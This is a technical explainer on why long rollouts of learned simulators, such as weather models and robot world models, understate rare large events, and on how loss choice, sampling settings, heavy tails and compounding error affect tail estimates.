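# Rare large events in long rollouts of learned simulators: why they go missing and how to estimate them

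## Learned simulators, rollouts and rare events

A learned simulator, also called a world model, learns from data to predict a system's next state. It then takes the system's place by running forward on its own predictions, and people read the result much as they would a physics simulation. Forecasters run such models for weather and climate, and roboticists train controllers inside them. One worry is that these runs shrink toward typical outcomes and so understate rare, large events, such as a record heatwave or a robot's fall. For example, Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, reports that control policies for a four-legged robot fell in all 80 episodes of a physics test, while at most 0.2% of 512 imagined episodes ended in a fall in the learned simulators where the policies had trained.

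Whether that case is typical depends on what the simulator predicts at each step, how long it runs, and what counts as the event.

### From one step to a rollout

At the core of a learned simulator sits a one-step model, which maps the present state, and often a few past states, to the next state. A deterministic model gives one prediction for each input. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, write it as the present state plus a learned change:

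x̂(t+1) = x(t) + f(x(t), x(t−1), …)

A probabilistic model gives a distribution of next states, from which the user draws a sample:

x̂(t+1) ~ p( · | x(t), x(t−1), …)

Both kinds work from the same information. They differ in what they return, a point or a spread.

A rollout, or autoregressive run, feeds each prediction back in as the next input. The number of steps it covers, or the length of time, is its horizon. Horizons vary enormously between fields. A ten-day weather forecast in six-hour steps takes 40 steps, and a climate run over the years 1979 to 2024 at the same step takes about 67,000. Singh's robot receives commands 50 times a second, so a 100-step rollout covers two seconds of walking. Sampling a probabilistic model many times from one start gives an ensemble, a set of rollouts whose spread expresses uncertainty. (The word also covers a set of separately trained models.)

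Many systems respond to an agent's actions. An action-conditioned model therefore predicts the next state from both the current state x(t) and the action a(t). The agent chooses its actions by a rule called its policy. At each step of a rollout, the policy picks an action based on the predicted state, and the model uses that state and action to predict the next state. An error in the model can therefore change what the agent does, which changes the states the model predicts next.

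The tail of a probability distribution is the part that contains its rare, large outcomes. To tell whether a learned simulator gets the tail wrong, we must compare it with a reference system, which is either the real system or a trusted simulator.

### Three different complaints

The complaint that learned simulators "miss extremes" can mean that a single rollout is too smooth, that the distribution over many sampled rollouts has too thin a tail, or that the model lacks a particular rare transition. Evidence for one of these faults is weak evidence for the others.

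Smoothness is the easiest to explain. A model that minimises squared error does best by predicting the average of the possible futures (regression to the mean), and the average of several sharp futures is blurred. Beucler and colleagues explain that a weather map with a sharp feature in the wrong place is penalised twice, once where the feature is missing and once where it wrongly appears, so a smoother map scores better. One can detect this smoothing by comparing the fine-scale variance and peak heights of one rollout with those of one stretch of the reference system at the same lead time. This comparison doesn't prove that the model is at fault, because the mean of a perfect ensemble is also smooth. A smooth rollout may be an excellent average that the user has mistaken for a sample of what could happen.

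A simulator with a thin tail produces large events too rarely, which no single rollout can reveal. Detecting this requires pooling many sampled rollouts, measuring how often the event occurs, and comparing that frequency with the reference frequency for the same starting conditions and horizon, with error bars on both. Sharp, realistic-looking samples do not show that the frequency is right, and neither does good calibration of each variable on its own, which Beucler and colleagues point out leaves the dependence between variables and places unchecked.

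For example, suppose the temperature anomalies at ten weather stations each have a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.5 between any two stations. Their average then has a standard deviation of 0.74. A model that reproduces each station's distribution but draws the stations independently would pass a station-by-station check, yet its average would have a standard deviation of only 0.32. If the anomalies follow a normal distribution, this lowers the chance that the regional average exceeds 1.5 from about 2% to about one in a million.

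Measuring short-range accuracy also can't replace counting rare events. Developers train most autoregressive climate models on errors over a few days, but users want statistics over years or decades. Beucler and colleagues warn that a lower short-range error does not guarantee a smaller climate bias.

A missing transition is a harder problem. Suppose a system makes a sudden jump at random, once in 10,000 steps on average. A training record of 10,000 steps then has a 37% chance of containing no jumps. A model that perfectly fits a record without jumps may be unable to produce one, no matter how many rollouts are run. The training record for Singh's rebuilt simulators, for example, is 10,000 rows of steady trotting with no falls.

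If an event never appears in ordinary rollouts, the simulator may be unable to produce it, or may produce it too rarely to show up in a small sample. A better test is to start the simulator from states and actions that came just before the event in the reference system and led to it, then sample from there. If the event follows in the reference system but practically never in the simulator, the simulator lacks the transition. Searching the training data can help explain this result but can't replace the test, since a model may extrapolate correctly to values absent from its training data. Beucler and colleagues' review claims only that AI weather models *can* do worse than physics-based models on record-breaking extremes outside their training data, which could be because the models can't produce those extremes or because they produce them too rarely.

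### A running example

A system simple enough to solve on paper makes these distinctions easier to hold on to. Let

x(t+1) = 0.99 x(t) + noise,

where the noise is a fresh draw at every step from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each step keeps 99% of the present value and adds a shock. Statisticians call this a first-order autoregressive process. One might think of x as a temperature anomaly that fades slowly while the weather keeps disturbing it.

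In the long run the variance v is the same at every step, so v = 0.99² v + 1. This gives v = 1/0.0199 ≈ 50.3 and a standard deviation of about 7.09. We call it a *large event* when x is above three standard deviations, or about 21.3. In the long run this has probability 0.00135 at any given step, or one step in 741.

From x = 0, a single shock would have to be more than 21 standard deviations to produce a large event, which for practical purposes never happens. A large event builds up over many steps in which positive shocks outweigh negative ones faster than x decays. The starting point therefore affects the chance of a large event for a long time. Ten steps after a start at zero, x has a standard deviation of about 3.0, so the threshold is seven standard deviations away and the chance of being above it is around one in a trillion. After 100 steps the chance is 0.0006, still only about half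 its long-run value.

The example also shows that a learned simulator can produce events that are missing from its training data. If a model were trained only on stretches where x stayed below 15, but still recovered the factor 0.99 and the size of the noise, its rollouts would pass 21.3 at the right rate.

### How the chance grows with the length of the run

Usually we want to know whether the event happens at all during a run, rather than at one given time step. If the steps were independent, the chance of at least one large event in T steps would be 1 − (1 − 0.00135)^T, which is 74% at T = 1,000. But the steps in the running example are far from independent. Values 69 steps apart still have a correlation of one half, so when x is above the threshold at one step, it is probably near the threshold at the next.

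The quantity that takes this into account is the return period, the average time between events at least as large as a given size. Lestang, Ragone and colleagues (2017), in *Computing return times or return periods with rare event algorithms*, define it as the average time one has to wait, from an arbitrary moment, until the system next exceeds the threshold. For rare events this agrees with the average time between independent events, and it spares the analyst from deciding where one event stops and another begins. If the system forgets its past within a time much shorter than both the run and the return period r, separate events arrive almost like a Poisson process, that is, at random and at a constant average rate. The chance of at least one event in a run of length T is then

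1 − exp(−T/r).

A "hundred-year flood" under these assumptions has a 63% chance of occurring in any given century.

Lestang and colleagues study the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, the continuous-time version of the running example, and give an exact integral for its mean waiting time. With the example's numbers, the integral gives about 8,650 steps for a run that starts at zero. The step-by-step version must take longer, as *Ergodic Estimation and Model Assessment for Dynamic Exceedance Times* (2024) observes for the same two processes, because a continuous path can cross the threshold and return between two steps. A standard correction, which raises the threshold by 0.58 times the noise's standard deviation, gives about 10,700 steps.

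That is more than fourteen times the 741 that one gets by dividing 1 by 0.00135. Both numbers are right. Steps above the threshold do make up one in 741 of all steps, but they come in clusters of about fourteen on average, with long quiet stretches between the clusters. For runs that begin at a typical moment of the system's long-run behaviour, the effect is large:

| Length of run | Chance of a large event if steps were independent | Chance in the running example (approximate) |
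|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 13% | 1% |
| 1,000 steps | 74% | 9% |
| 10,000 steps | over 99.9% | 61% |

Lestang and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated series a million correlation times long, with the threshold at about 3.5 standard deviations. Most of the gaps between successive crossings were short, about as long as the system's memory, and came from x fluctuating around the threshold. Once they discarded those, the remaining gaps followed the exponential distribution expected for a Poisson process.

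Extreme-value statistics measures this clustering with the extremal index Θ, which lies between 0 and 1. *Some variations on the extremal index* (2021) explains why Θ can be interpreted as the reciprocal of the expected cluster size, so n exceedances amount to roughly nΘ independent events. *Extremal clustering in non-stationary random sequences* (2019) covers the Gaussian autoregressive process, the family to which the running example belongs. For this process the index is exactly 1, because clustering disappears in the limit of ever higher thresholds. At a finite threshold, clustering can still be strong, and it grows with the correlation from one step to the next. In the running example, the effective index at three standard deviations is about 0.07. Using the textbook value of 1 instead would overstate the chance of an event in 1,000 steps eightfold.

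A learned simulator can therefore match the reference at every time step and still get the risk over a run badly wrong, because its events last too long or end too soon.

Lestang and colleagues exclude systems with long-term memory from the exponential formula. For such systems, according to *Distribution of Return Periods of Rare Events in Correlated Time Series*, the mean interval between exceedances is the same as for independent data, but gaps much shorter and much longer than the mean are both more likely. Volpi, Fiori and colleagues (2015) write in *One hundred years of return period* that, in hydrology, the return period may not fully describe the probability of failure when a process depends on its own past. The return period is only an average, and the owner of a dam with a fixed design life needs the probability of failure over that life.

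### What the estimator has to settle first

Anyone running a simulator first has to decide which event to study, over what horizon, under whose actions, and which reference to compare the results with.

A heatwave may mean one very hot afternoon or a week of unbroken heat, so the event needs a careful definition. *Extremes and Recurrence in Dynamical Systems* (2016) cites heat-stress indices as a case in which an extreme is defined by persistence above a threshold. The waiting time for an event and its duration are separate properties, and a simulator may get one right and the other wrong. *A statistical physics and dynamical systems perspective on geophysical extreme events* (2023) treats them as separate problems. In the running example, a single step above 21.3 counts as an event.

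An event's probability must be stated with both a horizon and a starting state. The figure of about 9% is for 1,000 steps from a typical moment. The chance is far higher for a run that starts at x = 20, and almost zero for a ten-step run that starts at x = 0.

When an agent acts in the simulator, the event's definition must include the agent's policy, because a robot's fall rate depends on which policy controls it. In the same physics model, the robot fell every time under Singh's policies but in 1 of 80 episodes under the policy released by the original simulator's developers.

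What an estimate measures depends on the reference it is checked against. Beucler and colleagues note that testing a climate emulator against held-out simulations establishes its fidelity to the simulator that produced them, not to the Earth. Singh tested only on a hand-built physics model, so the 80 falls out of 80 are falls in that model, and how often the same policies would make a real robot fall remains unmeasured.

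## Choosing what one step predicts: an average or a spread of outcomes

Two one-step models with the same architecture and training set can handle rare events quite differently if their loss functions differ. The loss determines whether a step returns the average of the possible next states, their median, or a random draw from them.

### Squared error gives the mean, absolute error the median

Fix the present state and let Y be the next state, which may still vary. Let m be the average of Y given the present state, and let c be the single value that the model returns. Then

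E[(Y − c)²] = Var(Y) + (m − c)².

The cross term is zero because Y − m averages to zero. Var(Y) doesn't depend on c, so the error is lowest when c = m. With enough data and a flexible enough network, training on squared error therefore leads the network to predict the conditional mean, which is the regression to the mean described earlier.

Expected absolute error is smallest when c is the median of Y. Raising c slightly increases |Y − c| when Y is below c and decreases it by the same amount when Y is above c, so it lowers the expected error as long as Y is more likely to be above c than below it. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) calls squared error "consistent" for the mean and absolute error "consistent" for the median, and advises anyone who asks for a single-valued forecast to name the target or the score in advance.

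The choice matters a lot for rare events. Suppose a robot has a 2% chance of falling in the next second, and we write 1 for a fall and 0 for staying upright. A model trained with squared error predicts 0.02, which is the correct probability of a fall but describes a state the robot is never in. A model trained with absolute error predicts 0, which leaves out the possibility of a fall.

### How much spread the mean throws away

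The law of total variance splits the variance of the outcome Y, over all present states X, into two parts:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X]) + E[Var(Y | X)].

The variance of the next state is the variance of its mean given the present state, plus the average variance that remains once we know the present state. A perfect mean forecast reproduces only the first part.

In the running example, the mean k steps ahead is 0.99^k times the present value, so its variance is 0.99^(2k) times the variance of x. The table shows a mean rollout from x = 15 alongside the true chance, at each listed step, that x is above 21.3, the threshold for a large event.

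| Steps ahead | Share of variance the mean keeps | Mean rollout started at 15 | True chance of being above 21.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 14.9 | practically 0 |
| 10 | 82% | 13.6 | 0.5% |
| 30 | 55% | 11.1 | 1.6% |
| 100 | 13% | 5.5 | 0.8% |

A one-step test would barely show a problem, since 98% of the variance survives. But the rollout omits the random shocks at every step, so it decays toward zero while the real chance of a large event rises. At 100 steps, mean forecasts made from typical starting points have a standard deviation of about 2.6, so the threshold is eight standard deviations away. Starting the mean model from many slightly different values would not help, because in this example the differences between runs shrink by 1% at every step.

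Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, derive the same shrinkage from correlation. Suppose the target has standard deviation 1, and a forecast has standard deviation σ and correlation ρ with the target. The expected squared error is σ² + 1 − 2σρ, which is smallest at σ = ρ. In the running example, ρ is 0.99^k, or 0.37 at 100 steps. The forecast's variance is then ρ², which is the 13% in the table.

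Subich and colleagues then apply the argument separately to each spatial scale of a weather map. Small features are harder to predict than large ones, so training on squared error flattens them more. They trained a coarse version of GraphCast, Google DeepMind's deterministic weather model, and tracked temperature features about 400 km across. After a brief adjustment, the ratio of predicted to real amplitude stayed close to the correlation between predicted and real features for the rest of training, as the formula predicts.

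The amount of missing variance also depends on the variable. *Scale-aware and spatially-localised optimisation of kilometre-scale MLWP models* (2026) reports that a model trained with squared error had too little variance at short wavelengths in its forecasts one day ahead. The shortfall was modest for temperature near the ground but pronounced for wind and rainfall. The same model had too much variance at wavelengths that matched its internal mesh, most clearly in rainfall. Someone who measures only total variance could miss both errors if they partly cancel.

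### When the mean loses nothing, and why that seldom lasts

If the present state X fully determines the next state Y, then Var(Y | X) is zero and the conditional mean equals the true next state. Squared-error training then doesn't reduce variability, and a model that has learned the rule exactly can run indefinitely while keeping the system's full variability, including its extremes.

One simple system doubles a number between 0 and 1 at each step and keeps only the part after the decimal point, so 0.30 becomes 0.60, then 0.20, then 0.40. Anyone who knows the number exactly can predict every later value. But if the training data record it to only two decimals, the true value could lie anywhere in an interval of width 0.01. That interval doubles at each step and covers the whole range after seven steps. The best squared-error forecast is still good one step ahead, but ten steps ahead it is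 about 0.5 whatever the input, even though the system has no randomness.

Weather data leave out much more than the decimals lost to rounding. GraphCast predicts about 86 million numbers for each six-hour step, but its grid points are a quarter of a degree apart, and a single thunderstorm can fit between them. Its variables also exclude soil moisture, so two afternoons with identical recorded weather can heat up differently over wet and dry ground. Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) point out in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* that the effects of whatever the recorded state leaves out appear random given the model's inputs. The same is true for a robot whose sensors don't measure how slippery the floor is. Adding a few past states to the input recovers some of the missing information, which is one reason weather models often take two states.

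Longer steps also lose more variance. In the running example, a model that advances 100 steps at once loses 87% of the variance in that jump, while a single-step model loses 2% per step.

Training over many steps can have much the same effect as using a long step. After an initial phase, developers often train the model on short rollouts and average the error over all the steps. This changes nothing in the running example, because repeated multiplication by 0.99 is already the best forecast at every horizon. But it has a large effect in a chaotic system, where the next few hours may be almost fully determined but the third day isn't. Lowering the error on the third day means predicting something closer to an average, which wasn't necessary for the first step. When Subich and colleagues extended training to 12 steps, or 72 hours, forecasts at the longer lead times became smoother.

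Developers may want some extra blur, up to a point. *Technical overview and architecture of the FastNet Machine Learning weather prediction model* (2025) concludes that it lowered the root-mean-square error for training runs of up to seven steps. Beyond seven, the forecasts became blurrier without becoming more accurate.

Smoothing is easy to see in FuXi, a weather model from Fudan University, because it uses separate networks for days 0–5, 5–10 and 10–15. *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (Decancq, Mortier and colleagues, 2026) compared it with five other learned models and three physics-based systems. FuXi had the lowest average temperature error at 10–15 days, 8% below that of simply forecasting the normal temperature for the date, so someone choosing a simulator by average error would have picked it. But its small-scale detail dropped sharply between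 day 10 and day 11, where the last network takes over, and over most of the globe its rollouts for days 10–15 varied 25–75% less than ERA5, the reconstruction of past weather used as the reference. Decancq and colleagues attribute the drop to training on absolute error, which teaches a model to predict the median, so predicting the median instead of the mean did not prevent smoothing here.

A developer can reduce the smoothing without making the model probabilistic. Subich and colleagues split squared error into two penalties, one for features of the wrong size and one for features that don't line up with the real ones. They then rewrote the second penalty so that shrinking a feature no longer reduces it. After further training on this loss, GraphCast's effective resolution, roughly the smallest scale at which it keeps realistic variance, improved from 1,250 km to 160 km. *FastNet* (2025)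 tested a similar loss and found much less smoothing as the forecast lengthened, while root-mean-square errors were only a few percent higher than with squared error.

These gains help anyone who needs one sharp map, but they help less with counting rare events, as the running example shows. If a deterministic model must return a positive multiple of x and keep the full variance, it can only return x itself. Over many starting points, this model puts exactly the right share of values above 21.3. But a rollout that starts at 15 stays there forever, and one that starts at 22 is a single endless large event. (A sharpened weather model does not freeze like this, because chaotic dynamics keep its state changing.) A deterministic model can therefore keep the full variance without representing uncertainty about the next state, which requires a probabilistic model.

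### Diffusion and flow matching

A diffusion model builds the next state by removing noise in stages. In training, the developer adds Gaussian noise of a known size σ to a true next state, and a network learns to recover the clean state from the noisy one, given the present state and σ. To draw a sample, the user starts from pure noise and repeatedly moves it a little way toward the network's estimate of the clean state, lowering σ each time.

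Most diffusion weather models train their denoising network on squared error, as Subich and colleagues note, yet they can still produce a spread of outcomes. Consider a next state that is either −1 or +1 with equal chance. An ordinary squared-error model predicts the average, 0. A denoising network given a noisy value z, with noise level σ, should return tanh(z/σ²), the average of the two states weighted by how well each explains z. With σ = 3 and z = 3, this is 0.32, which is still between the two states. With σ = 0.3 and z = 0.9, it is practically 1. The network always returns an average, but in the last stages it averages only over states that closely resemble the nearly finished sample, so the result is barely blurred. Half of all starting noises end at −1 and half at +1. If the chances were 98% and 2%, then 2% of the samples would end at the rare state, provided that the network had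 learned the averages accurately.

Flow matching is similar. It mixes a data point with a noise sample in varying proportions, and the network learns the average direction in which such mixtures move from noise to data. The sampler then starts from new noise and follows that direction.

*GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and Alet, 2023) uses diffusion to sample each 12-hour step of a 15-day rollout. It beat the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) on 97.4% of 1,320 forecast targets. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) describes ArchesWeatherGen, which uses a squared-error model for the mean and flow matching for the remainder. This split follows the law of total variance almost literally. But if the mean model fits its training years too closely, the remainders in those years are too small, and a generator trained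 on them would learn too little spread.

### Training on the continuous ranked probability score

Diffusion needs many passes through the network for every step of the rollout. A cheaper approach feeds random numbers into the network along with the present state and trains it on a score for whole distributions, usually the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Let F(z) be the forecast probability that the outcome is at most z, and let y be the actual outcome. Then

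CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

where 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 if y is at most z and 0 otherwise. Lower is better.

For any single threshold z, the integrand is the squared error of a probability forecast for a yes-or-no event, known as the Brier score. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) describes CRPS as the integral of these scores. That makes its behaviour easy to derive. If G is the true distribution, the average of 1{y ≤ z} is G(z), and the argument that gave us the conditional mean now gives

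expected CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − G(z))² dz + ∫ G(z)(1 − G(z)) dz.

The forecast does not affect the second integral, and the first is zero only when F equals G. Squared error therefore still produces an average, but the average of a yes-or-no outcome is the probability of a yes. A forecast with the right probability at every threshold has the whole distribution right, including its spread.

An equivalent form is easier to train on. With X and X′ as two independent samples from the model,

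CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|.

The first term rewards samples close to the outcome, and the second rewards samples that differ from each other. For one step of the running example, suppose the model has the right mean but gives its noise a standard deviation of s, where the true value is 1. The expected score is then proportional to √(1 + s²) − s/√2, which is smallest at s = 1. The expected score is 0.564 at s = 1 and 0.798 at s = 0, where the model predicts only the mean.

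Training has to estimate this score from a handful of samples, and the details affect the spread. The ordinary estimate for M samples also averages |X − X′| over each sample paired with itself, which is always zero, so it gives too little credit for spread. With two samples, minimising it in the running example would lead to s = 0.38. The "fair" version leaves out the self-pairs and restores s = 1. For two samples it is

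½|x₁ − y| + ½|x₂ − y| − ½|x₁ − x₂|.

Alet and colleagues train their model, FGN, with exactly two samples. Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024), in *AIFS-CRPS*, the paper on ECMWF's CRPS-trained model, point out a flaw in the fair CRPS: if x₁ equals y, the loss is zero wherever x₂ lies. They therefore use a blend of 95% fair and 5% ordinary CRPS. By the same calculation, this blend has its minimum at s = 0.95 with two samples and s = 0.98 with four. At s = 0.95, large events in the running example would be about 1.7 times rarer. These figures assume one-dimensional normal noise and don't measure the spread of AIFS-CRPS itself, but they show that a small change to the loss can affect how often large events occur.

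Both models draw fresh noise at every step. Reusing one draw e for a whole rollout would be a serious mistake because it would drive x toward 100e in the running example. Lang and colleagues compared forecasts at one and ten days. A squared-error version of their model had lost small-scale detail by day ten, but the members of the CRPS-trained ensemble showed no visible blurring, even though their training also included rollouts of up to 72 hours. Multi-step training doesn't cause blurring here because the best forecast under CRPS is the full distribution at every lead time.

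These weather models compute CRPS separately at each location, so the loss doesn't directly reward modelling the dependence between places correctly. Under this loss, the model from the introduction that drew ten correlated stations independently would score just as well as one that drew them with the right correlations. Alet and colleagues rely on the architecture instead. FGN feeds the same 32 random numbers into all parts of the globe, which makes it hard for the model to vary one place independently of its neighbours. They report that FGN's joint structure is better than GenCast's in most of the cases they examined. Anyone estimating the probability of a regional event should still check the joint structure in that region.

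CRPS also penalizes errors in the tail very weakly. At s = 0.9, the expected score in the running example is only 0.3% worse than at the optimum. Suppose the example's noise also includes the random jump from the introduction, which happens once in 10,000 steps, and that the jump has size 20. A model that never jumps has an expected score only about 0.0000002 worse, because CRPS squares the missing probability. Training can easily leave such a small error uncorrected. *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of extremes using continuous ranked probability score distributions* (2019) shows that a forecast with the wrong kind of tail can score almost as well as the true one, and *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (2019) extends this to all proper scores, under some technical conditions.

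In practice, models often still predict the tail well. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, found that GenCast and FGN were both close to calibrated for extreme heat three days ahead. This result is part of a wider dispute over forecasting record-breaking weather.

### Sampler settings that thin the tail

A model that has learned the right distribution may still produce too few rare events because of how the user draws samples. Many samplers have a *temperature* setting, and lowering it makes them favour likely outcomes. For Gaussian noise, lowering the temperature means multiplying the noise by a number below 1.

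In the running example, multiplying the noise by 0.9 also cuts the long-run standard deviation by 10%, so the threshold of 21.3 goes from 3 to 3.33 standard deviations above the mean. The chance of being above it at a given step drops from 0.00135 to 0.00043, which makes the large event about three times rarer, even though the change in noise is hard to notice in any single rollout.

Some world models instead pick the next state from a list of discrete codes, each with a probability. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If two codes have probabilities of 98% and 2%, a temperature of 0.8 lowers the rarer code's probability to about 0.77%.

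These reductions in probability multiply when an event needs several unlikely steps. If a robot falls only when three 2% outcomes happen in a row, the probability of a fall is 0.02³ = 0.000008, or one in 125,000. Sampling at a temperature of 0.8 makes it about 18 times smaller. Many samplers also truncate, or discard the least likely outcomes. One common rule keeps the smallest set of outcomes whose probabilities add up to, say, 95%. If the likely code has a probability of 98%, it fills the set alone, and the sampler always discards the 2% code. The simulated robot then cannot fall, so even a million rollouts without a fall would not be evidence that the robot is safe.

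Truncation does less harm when an event builds up gradually. In the running example, discarding every shock beyond two standard deviations makes large events about four times rarer, but they can still happen because many moderate shocks can add up.

*Guidance* is less predictable, because it can shrink or inflate the tail depending on where the rollout starts. It runs a diffusion model with and without its conditioning information, here the present state, and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions, which tends to give samples that fit the condition more strongly. For a model of the running example that jumps 100 steps at once, a guidance weight of 2 reduces the spread and also pushes the mean further from zero. The chance of ending above the threshold then falls by half or a little more for a rollout that starts at x = 0, but rises several-fold for one that starts at x = 15.

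These settings are all acceptable for making attractive or typical samples. But the default for estimating a probability should be full noise, no truncation and no guidance, and a reported fall rate means little without the settings used to produce it.

### Heavy tails from Gaussian noise

Even a perfectly sampled model may produce too few large events for some variables. Rainfall, stock returns and turbulent accelerations can have *heavy* tails, which fall off more slowly than any exponential. With a power law, one kind of heavy tail, doubling the size of an event might make it eight times rarer, whatever its original size. Under a normal distribution, going from three standard deviations to six makes an event more than a million times rarer.

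Most generative models start from Gaussian noise and transform it with a neural network. Standard networks are *Lipschitz* functions, meaning there is a limit L on how steeply the output can change with the input. In one dimension, |f(z) − f(0)| ≤ L|z|, so an output at distance t from f(0) requires a noise value of size at least t/L. The probability of such a noise value falls off as fast as the Gaussian's tail. *Copula & Marginal Flows* (2019) similarly proves that a generator's tails decay at least as fast as those of a shifted and rescaled version of its noise.

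Tam and Dunson (2025), in *On the Statistical Capacity of Deep Generative Models*, give a general theorem. For Gaussian noise z, a finite network f with Lipschitz constant L, and any direction u of length 1 in the output space,

P(|u·(f(z) − E f(z))| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−t²/C²),

where C is proportional to L. More training data or a larger network cannot remove the limit, because any finite network has some finite L. Tam and Dunson extend the theorem to diffusion models, with a constant for each denoising step. They also trained several generative adversarial networks (GANs, which turn noise into a sample in one pass) and a diffusion model on 10,000 draws from a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that its variance is infinite. The samples matched the centre of the data and contained none of its outliers.

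Bounded noise makes the problem worse because a Lipschitz network maps it to bounded output. *Pareto GAN* (2021) trained a network with uniform input noise on a mixture of two Cauchy distributions, and every sample fell between −15 and 15. Truncating a model's Gaussian noise likewise bounds the output of a single step.

But the theorem applies only to the far end of the tail and doesn't determine where the shortfall begins. For diffusion models, C grows with the product of the constants of all the denoising steps. Fifty steps with a constant of 1.2 each allow the noise to stretch about 9,000-fold. *Deterministic diffusion models for Lagrangian turbulence* (2025) used a diffusion model with ordinary Gaussian noise and closely matched the distribution of a particle's acceleration in turbulent flow, including bursts of 50 standard deviations and more. So although the theorem is a good reason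 to distrust extrapolation far beyond the data, it is a weak reason to assume that a model fails at levels the data cover. It gives no reason for concern in the running example, because the tails there are Gaussian.

Rainfall is a harder case in practice. *Adapting Noise to Data* (2025) compared three kinds of starting noise on 100,000 weather samples with a grid spacing of about 3 km, and measured the relative error in how often rain exceeded its 99.9th percentile. The error was 97% with Gaussian noise, 89% with heavy-tailed Student-t noise, and 76% with noise whose shape the model learned from the data. With the learned noise, the error in the *magnitude* of extreme rain was only 6%, so a modeller who checked only magnitudes would have missed the large error in frequency. *Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching via Random Clocks* (2026), which builds heavy-tailed noise by mixing Gaussians of random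 size, also reports gains over a Gaussian version on weather fields.

Cherkaoui, Halconruy and Ocello (2026), in *Do Heavy Tails Help Diffusion?*, doubt that heavier-tailed noise is a general remedy. They derived upper bounds on the error of one Gaussian and one heavy-tailed diffusion model. The heavy-tailed model starts sampling much closer to the right noise distribution, but in its bound the training errors accumulate over the whole denoising process and can outweigh this advantage. Upper bounds alone can't establish which model is worse, but their experiments on synthetic and real data also support the doubt, with Gaussian models sometimes doing better even on heavy-tailed targets.

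Another option is to transform the data instead of changing the noise. *Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching* (Pachebat, 2026) replaces each value x with sign(x)·log(1 + |x|), trains an ordinary flow-matching model on the result, and reverses the transformation after sampling. The logarithm turns a power-law tail into an exponential one, which is far easier to learn. Since the reverse step is not Lipschitz and is applied outside the network, the theorem no longer rules out a heavy-tailed output. In 2,880 runs on synthetic data, this was the only method tested that never diverged severely. However, the reverse step magnifies errors, so an error of 0.3 on the logarithmic scale becomes one of about 35% in the size of a large event.

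The choice of training noise can also limit how well a diffusion model reproduces extremes. *Extreme events and statistics in an AI emulator* (2026) describes a diffusion model of a high-resolution climate simulation in which the heaviest rainfall lay far more than ten standard deviations from the mean. The standard training recipe rarely used enough noise to mask values that large, so the network was trained little at the high noise levels where sampling begins. Spreading the training noise levels evenly on a logarithmic scale, up to a σ of 2,000, improved extreme rainfall but made no significant difference to extremes of wind or pressure.

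Even with a well-chosen training recipe, the tail a model learns depends partly on chance, because so few training examples lie there. Zhao, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Diachronic Sample Integration*, argue that the tail of a generative model fluctuates during training, so the final saved version may truncate the tail or produce spurious extremes. They pooled samples from versions saved at different points of one training run, which greatly reduced the error in tail-risk estimates for synthetic processes and high-frequency trading data. Pooling does not remove a bias that all the saved versions share, and close agreement between them can make a wrong tail look well established.

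## How one-step errors change the tail over a long horizon

A model can output a full distribution at every step, sample from it with full noise, and still get the tail wrong, because each small error feeds into the next input. This is usually called *compounding error*. There is a simple bound on it, which people often overinterpret.

### The standard bound

Let F be the real one-step map and G the learned one, and suppose they never differ by more than e. Suppose also that F has Lipschitz constant L, so one step moves two states at most L times further apart. Start both from the same state, and write E(k) for the distance between the rollout x̂ and the real trajectory x after k steps. One step later,

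|G(x̂) − F(x)| ≤ |G(x̂) − F(x̂)| + |F(x̂) − F(x)| ≤ e + L·E(k).

The model adds a new error of at most e, and the system stretches the old error by at most L. Since E(0) = 0, the bound is e after one step, e + Le after two, and after H steps

E(H) ≤ e(1 + L + … + L^(H−1)) = e(L^H − 1)/(L − 1).

If L = 1, the sum is eH. If L is below 1, the sum never exceeds e/(1 − L). With e = 0.01 and H = 100, the bound is about 0.1 for L = 0.9, 1 for L = 1, and about 1,400 for L = 1.1. The argument also applies to noisy systems if the model and the real system receive the same shocks.

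In this derivation, e is the error at states the rollout visits, whereas a held-out test measures the error at real states. One can rearrange the proof to use the error at real states, but L must then be the model's Lipschitz constant instead of the system's. A low test error on real data therefore guarantees little if the learned map amplifies errors strongly.

The error bound can be huge even when the tail is right. In the doubling system from the previous section, L is 2, so an error of one millionth can grow to cover the whole range in 20 steps. Two runs of the real system that start a millionth apart separate just as fast, yet both visit every region at the right rate.

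A small error bound also doesn't show that the tail is right, because it uses absolute values, which discard the direction of the error. Suppose a model of the running example has learned the factor 0.98 instead of 0.99. As long as x stays between −30 and 30, its one-step error is at most 0.3, and with L = 0.98 the bound is 0.3/0.02 = 15. A real value of 21.3 could then appear in the rollout as anything from about 6 to 36. Large events become rarer if the errors point toward the average and more common if they point away from it.

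### Learning 0.98 instead of 0.99

Suppose this model has the right noise and only the factor is wrong. Its prediction is then off by 0.01x, which adds 0.0001 × 50.3, or about 0.005, to the mean squared error. The noise contributes an unavoidable 1, so the total rises by about 0.5%.

The model's long-run variance is 1/(1 − 0.98²) ≈ 25.3, so its standard deviation is 5.03 instead of 7.09. This puts the threshold of 21.3 at 4.23 standard deviations from the mean instead of 3. The model exceeds the threshold in one step out of 86,000, about 115 times less often than the real system, which exceeds it in one out of 741.

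| Learned factor | Rise in one-step squared error | Long-run standard deviation | Large event, compared with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.5% | 5.03 | 115 times rarer |
| 0.985 | 0.13% | 5.80 | 11 times rarer |
| 0.989 | 0.005% | 6.76 | 1.6 times rarer |
| 0.99 | 0 | 7.09 | correct |
| 0.995 | 0.13% | 10.0 | 12 times more common |
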